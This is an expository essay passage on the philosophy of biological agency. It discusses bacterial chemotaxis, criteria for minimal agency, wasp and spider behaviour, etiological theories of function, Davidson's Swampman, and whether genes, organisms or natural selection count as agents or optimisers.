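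The cell finds food by changing how often it tumbles. Receptors on its surface respond quickly to an attractive chemical by making a tumble less likely. A slower chemical change in the receptors cancels this effect over the next few seconds, which acts as a short memory of how much of the chemical there was. While the concentration is rising, the fast response stays ahead of the slow one and the cell keeps swimming straight, but otherwise it soon tumbles.

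Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second and sets off up a food gradient as often as down it. Its runs last 1.5 seconds on average when going up and 1 second when going down. One average run of each kind takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. It therefore drifts towards the food at 4 micrometres a second (ignoring the brief tumbles), although it never picks a direction.

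When *Salmonella* cells swim towards a chemical that attracts them, nothing in the process represents a destination. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly raised the concentration of such a chemical all around some cells. The cells stopped tumbling for a while and swam straight ahead, though the concentration was the same everywhere. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, describes a bacterium's world as a single intensity that rises and falls, and the bacterium as having no access to its own movement through space.

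### Minimal and primitive agency

The bacterium has no intentions or plans, but it meets the three conditions that Barandiaran and his co-authors set for minimal agency in 2009. An agent must define itself as an individual, be the source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by norms of its own. They apply the conditions to several cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves a norm of its own? |
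|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming as its metabolism requires | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first condition is a reply to those who think an agent's boundary is up to the observer. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up one thing, a "workplace", only because of our interest in them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer, itself an agent, would need another observer, and so on. A cell avoids this regress because it keeps making its own membrane and the chemical machinery that makes the membrane.

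It is harder to say what makes something the source of an interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that the agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. A person diving off a cliff does this by jumping, and the bacterium does it by altering how its filaments turn. The agent need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird mostly uses the wind's. Statistical influence isn't a good guide, because a person who falls off a cliff descends in much the same way as one who dives.

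The norms come from what an organism has to do to keep existing. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, but a bacterium can fail to find food, and if it does, the processes that make up the bacterium run down.

However, Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use. A rat stops pressing a lever for food it has learned to dislike, but these bacteria keep swimming towards the useless chemicals. This is a problem for the third condition, because *Defining Agency* says in a footnote that a subsystem acts on the agent from outside if it follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the organism. By that standard, some of *E. coli*'s swimming is produced by a subsystem and not by the bacterium as a whole. An investigator could test whether the response is fixed by comparing starved and well-fed cells. *E. coli* also has receptors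 that respond to its own energy supply, so some of its swimming probably meets the condition.

A candle flame may also seem to qualify as an agent, since its heat keeps it burning by melting wax and drawing in air. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that an agent must compensate for threats to its existence, and a flame does nothing different when it is about to go out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes minimal agency to require a metabolism, but the 2009 definition is broader. It requires a network of processes that would each die out without the others, which could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. On this view, life is enough for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its dealings with its surroundings, but it isn't necessary.

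In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) instead counts behaviour as primitive agency if it is functional and belongs to the whole organism, not just to one of its parts. He doesn't require the organism to perceive or represent anything. This offers an answer to Frankfurt's question of why a spider's control of its legs belongs to the spider, while the widening of a person's pupils doesn't belong to the person. Walking is a coordinated movement of the whole spider. Running and tumbling also move the whole bacterium, though it is less clear that the whole bacterium controls them. One critic objects that no observation could refute Burge's account, and it is hard to say what would show that a coordinated movement came from only a part of the organism.

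Both definitions start from simple organisms. In *Agency* (2026), Elisabeth Pacherie argues that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to describe anything simpler except by what it lacks. For example, they can't say what a bacterium has that a rolling stone doesn't.

### Routines that look planned

The digger wasp *Sphex* seems a much better candidate for planning than a bacterium. *Sphexishness and Capability* describes how the female builds a burrow, finds a cricket and stings it, which paralyses it without killing it. She then drags it into the burrow, lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and leaves for good. When the grubs hatch, they have fresh food.

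In the usual version of the story, the wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance while she inspects the burrow. If an experimenter meanwhile moves the cricket a few centimetres away, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She does this every time the experimenter moves the cricket, supposedly without end. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone disturbs it.

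In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the observation to the French naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879 and follows the experiments up to 1985. He calls the story a questionable anecdote and contrasts its clear message with the studies' mixed results. Fabre reported that one wasp repeated her inspection about forty times, but that wasps from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions.

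Even if the wasp inspected her burrow again every time the cricket was moved, she might not be following a fixed sequence. Something may have disturbed the burrow too, so another look might be worthwhile. An investigator could test this by varying how dangerous the inspection is, or how much time and energy it takes, and seeing whether she ever skips it.

An animal that still reaches its goal after a disturbance isn't necessarily planning. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seem to study the route before they set off. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports experiments suggesting that the spider instead follows a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its view. If so, someone who assumed the spider had a plan would predict many of its detours correctly but be wrong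 about how it makes them.

Piping plovers are a harder case. A plover will act as if it has a broken wing, which draws predators away from its young, and it adjusts this display closely to the predator's position and movement. Carolyn Ristau concluded that the bird *wants* to lead the intruder away, because she thought only this explained the display's precision. Given the *Portia* case, we should accept her conclusion only if a serious search finds no simpler rule that explains the behaviour.

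### Purposes from past selection

A plover's display has a purpose even if the plover is unaware of it. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only pumping is their function. Ruth Millikan (1984) built a more detailed theory on the same idea. Roughly, a trait's function is an effect of earlier copies that helped bring about later ones.

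This gives traits purposes that nobody intended. It also explains how a trait can fail. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it exists as a result of earlier hearts pumping. Failure can even be normal. Millikan pointed out that hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, though that is their function.

The function of a behaviour may differ from its apparent goal. In an example of Wright's, freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with a lamp can show that they follow light. Wright thought the function of this movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady, and Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators, but on either account the function is not to follow light. Similarly, *E. coli* tracks certain chemicals as it swims, but this behaviour probably evolved because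 those chemicals usually come with food.

An organism isn't an agent just because natural selection has given one of its traits a function. The spines of a cactus are for keeping animals away, but they don't find animals or adjust to them. A function defines what counts as success, but other evidence is needed to show that the organism adjusts its behaviour to achieve it.

### Swampman

If purposes come from history, an exact copy without a history has no purposes. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it has any thoughts. He argued that it cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, or mean anything by its words, which it never learned.

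The example is awkward for Wright and Millikan too. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's did, but no earlier hearts explain its presence, so on their accounts pumping isn't its function. It would not be malfunctioning if it stopped, which many people find absurd.

Millikan accepts the conclusion. She had already written in 1984 that a double of a person produced by cosmic accident would have no beliefs or intentions. She replies that she wants to know what purposes are, not what people would say about imaginary cases. Chemists similarly wanted to know what water is, and a liquid that merely looked like water would not count against their answer. She adds that we can learn about one person's heart from another's because both come from common ancestors. Swampman resembles us only by coincidence, so we have no grounds for drawing conclusions about him from ourselves.

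This is a good defence of a theory about biological functions, but it is less convincing as a criterion of agency. If Swampman took a knife and chased someone, she would be right to predict that he would go round a locked door, even though he has no ancestors. He would also pass the adaptation test. He even has minimal agency from the first moment, because Barandiaran and colleagues derive norms from an organism's current needs, not its origins.

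Those who judge Swampman by his behaviour also face a difficulty. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out that he fits Davidson's surroundings by luck. If he had appeared on a planet whose inhabitants had a quite different language, or no culture at all, it would be hard to say what many of his thoughts were about, though he would still seem to have some about the physical objects around him. This difficulty affects which beliefs and aims we should ascribe to him more than whether he has any.

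### Treating organisms and genes as agents

Biologists often explain a trait as if the organism had chosen it. They might say that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. They don't have to believe that the rat reasons this way. According to *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha, such explanations help us understand how evolution shaped an organism, but leave open whether the organism really is an agent.

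Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* distinguishes two ways of applying the idea of agency to evolution. In type 1, we treat something that evolved, such as a rat, as an agent with goals. In type 2, we treat natural selection itself as the agent, as when we say that mother nature "designed" the rat. Okasha thinks type 1 is often justified but type 2 often leads to confusion.

Type 1 requires what he calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness, meaning roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. Okasha (2022) gives two real cases where this partly breaks down:

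- Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that kill all the sperm carrying a Y. The males produce far fewer sperm, which is bad for them, but every surviving sperm carries that X chromosome.
- An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. A sheep may then eat it, which the fluke needs in order to complete its life cycle.

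A biologist who asked what the ant was trying to achieve by climbing would get nowhere. The behaviour makes sense only as the fluke's.

Okasha thinks this shows that talk of goals is more than a metaphor. We can assign a function to each trait separately, but we can assign a goal to the whole organism only if those functions fit together. They usually do, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflicts among their genes. So when we say that an organism has a goal, we add something true that a list of its functions leaves out.

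When the parts of an organism don't share a goal, biologists often treat a gene as the agent instead. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy) stop the plant from producing pollen. This cannot be the plant's goal, but it helps those genes, because plants pass on mitochondria through seeds and not through pollen. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's book, the philosopher Wilson questions how far such cases force us to stop treating the plant as the agent. We could say that the plant *tolerates* sterility, or has decided to put up with it. We still treat people as agents when they have conflicting motives.

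Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees. But saying that the plant tolerates sterility is a weak explanation, because we could say the same about any harm to any organism, and it doesn't help us predict where the harm occurs. Thinking about the genes does help, because we would then expect sterility to come from genes that only mothers pass on.

Wilson's better example is the red fire ant. Workers with one genotype at a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens with another, probably recognising them by smell. We can describe a variant of the gene as eliminating its rival. But whole ants do the killing, so it isn't clear that we need to count the variant as an agent too.

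Genes are weak candidates for agency. According to Wilson, Okasha himself points out that they show neither goal-directed nor flexible behaviour. A variant of *Gp-9* would not try another route if its usual effect were blocked. Calling it an agent is a way to track which of its effects help it spread.

### Selection as an optimiser

Natural selection is a more plausible optimiser than a gene. Organisms vary, some variants leave more descendants, and those variants become more common. Over many generations this has produced eyes and wings, which are extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so selection's optimisation would be very high when measured in bits. Selection also resembles a search in which the organisms are the candidates and their numbers of descendants are the scores.

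Natural selection does not predict how well a variant will do. A chess program rejects a bad move before playing it, while selection removes a bad variant only after animals carrying it have died or failed to breed. Selection also favours variants only for how well they do now. The nerve fibres of the human eye run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. An octopus's eye has its fibres behind these cells and has no blind spot. Rewiring the human eye gradually would probably mean passing through stages with worse vision, and selection cannot favour those stages because they would lead to a better eye later.

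Selection can even make a whole population worse off. Suppose animals meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two cheats leave 1 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat leaves 4 and the cooperator none. A cheat does better than a cooperator whichever kind it meets, so cheating spreads until everyone cheats, and the average number of offspring falls from 3 to 1.

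Inheritance can also prevent selection from reaching the best result. One copy of the sickle-cell variant of a gene protects people against malaria, while two cause a serious disease. Suppose that everyone with one copy survives to adulthood, 80% of those with none do, and nobody with two does. Selection then leads to a stable state in which the variant makes up one in six copies of the gene and about 83% of people survive. Everyone would survive if they all had exactly one copy of the variant, but half of their children would then inherit none or two.

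A male who carries the sperm-killing X chromosome has only daughters. If this X replaced every other X in the population, no more sons would be born, and the population would die out. Selection among the chromosomes would still have favoured it at every step, unless harm to the males that carry it, or genes that suppress it, held it back.

Biologists have proved that selection increases fitness in certain models, but these models rely on assumptions that don't always hold. Okasha concludes that no theorem justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, so anyone who thinks a trait is optimal has to show it for that trait. If we call selection an optimiser, we should say what it optimises and under which conditions. "Leaving more copies than the present alternatives" is usually a safer answer than "the good of the species".

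### Whether a lineage adapts when its members cannot

Suppose someone adds a poison to everything that attracts a population of *E. coli*. The cells that swim towards these attractants stop dividing. A single cell fails the adaptation test because it cannot learn to stay away. Its slow receptor change only resets its sensitivity and doesn't record what the chemical did to it.

Now suppose one cell in a million has a mutation that stops the chemical from attracting it. These mutants avoid the poison and double every half hour. After ten hours, or 20 doublings, there are about a million times as many mutants, and they make up half of the population. The lineage now responds to the chemical differently because the old response led cells to the poison.

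We can check whether the lineage adapts because swimming affects reproduction by cutting the link between the two. If the experimenter chose by lottery which cells could divide, whatever they swam towards, the mutants would gain no advantage and the lineage would stop adapting. So the lineage together with selection seems to pass the test of Kenton and colleagues, much as a thermostat does together with its creation process. Unlike the thermostat, however, the lineage has no designers who do the adapting and know what they want.

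The lineage is still an odd sort of agent. It adapts only if a suitable mutant exists or turns up in time, and it can't use a warning to prepare for a future change. It fails the first condition of minimal agency because its cells don't depend on one another to stay alive. It also doesn't reliably adapt for its own benefit, as the sperm-killing chromosome shows. A doctor worried about drug resistance can use the test to anticipate changes that help variants reproduce, but it gives her no reason to think that the bacteria, as a group, are trying to survive.

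### What biological agency explains

A 1950s film by the biologist David Rogers shows a white blood cell called a neutrophil chasing a zigzagging bacterium among red blood cells, then catching and engulfing it. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) opens with this film and suggests that agency is a real and general feature of living things, though it has no widely accepted theory.

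Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, explain agency by how control works within hierarchically organised systems. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces it from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. He argues that such systems have their own form of causation, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

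Critics reply that a capacity for goal-directed behaviour explains nothing in biology. They argue that the capacity itself needs explaining, and that outside human thought, natural selection explains it. They also complain that the idea makes no testable predictions and call it an empty concept without a research programme.

The complaint is strongest against claims that agency is an extra cause in organisms, and weaker against using "agent" to classify them. Selection may explain why bacteria can steer, but we still need to know how they do it and whether anything else steers in the same way.

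Okasha (2022) raises a different doubt, that goal-directed processes may not form a natural class. A tadpole growing into a frog and a salmon finding its way home both reach an end point despite disturbances, but understanding one doesn't help explain how the other works. People also tend to see purposes where there are none. Okasha thinks the class is real only if its members share an internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal that helps to produce the behaviour. *E. coli* would then probably not belong to the class, because its receptors record recent concentrations but do not represent its destination.

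How we describe the neutrophil affects what we can predict about it. If we say that it is chasing the bacterium, we can predict that it will turn when the bacterium turns. If we say that it is following chemicals the bacterium gives off, we can predict this too, and also that it will crawl just as steadily towards a pipette leaking the same chemicals, even with no bacterium there.
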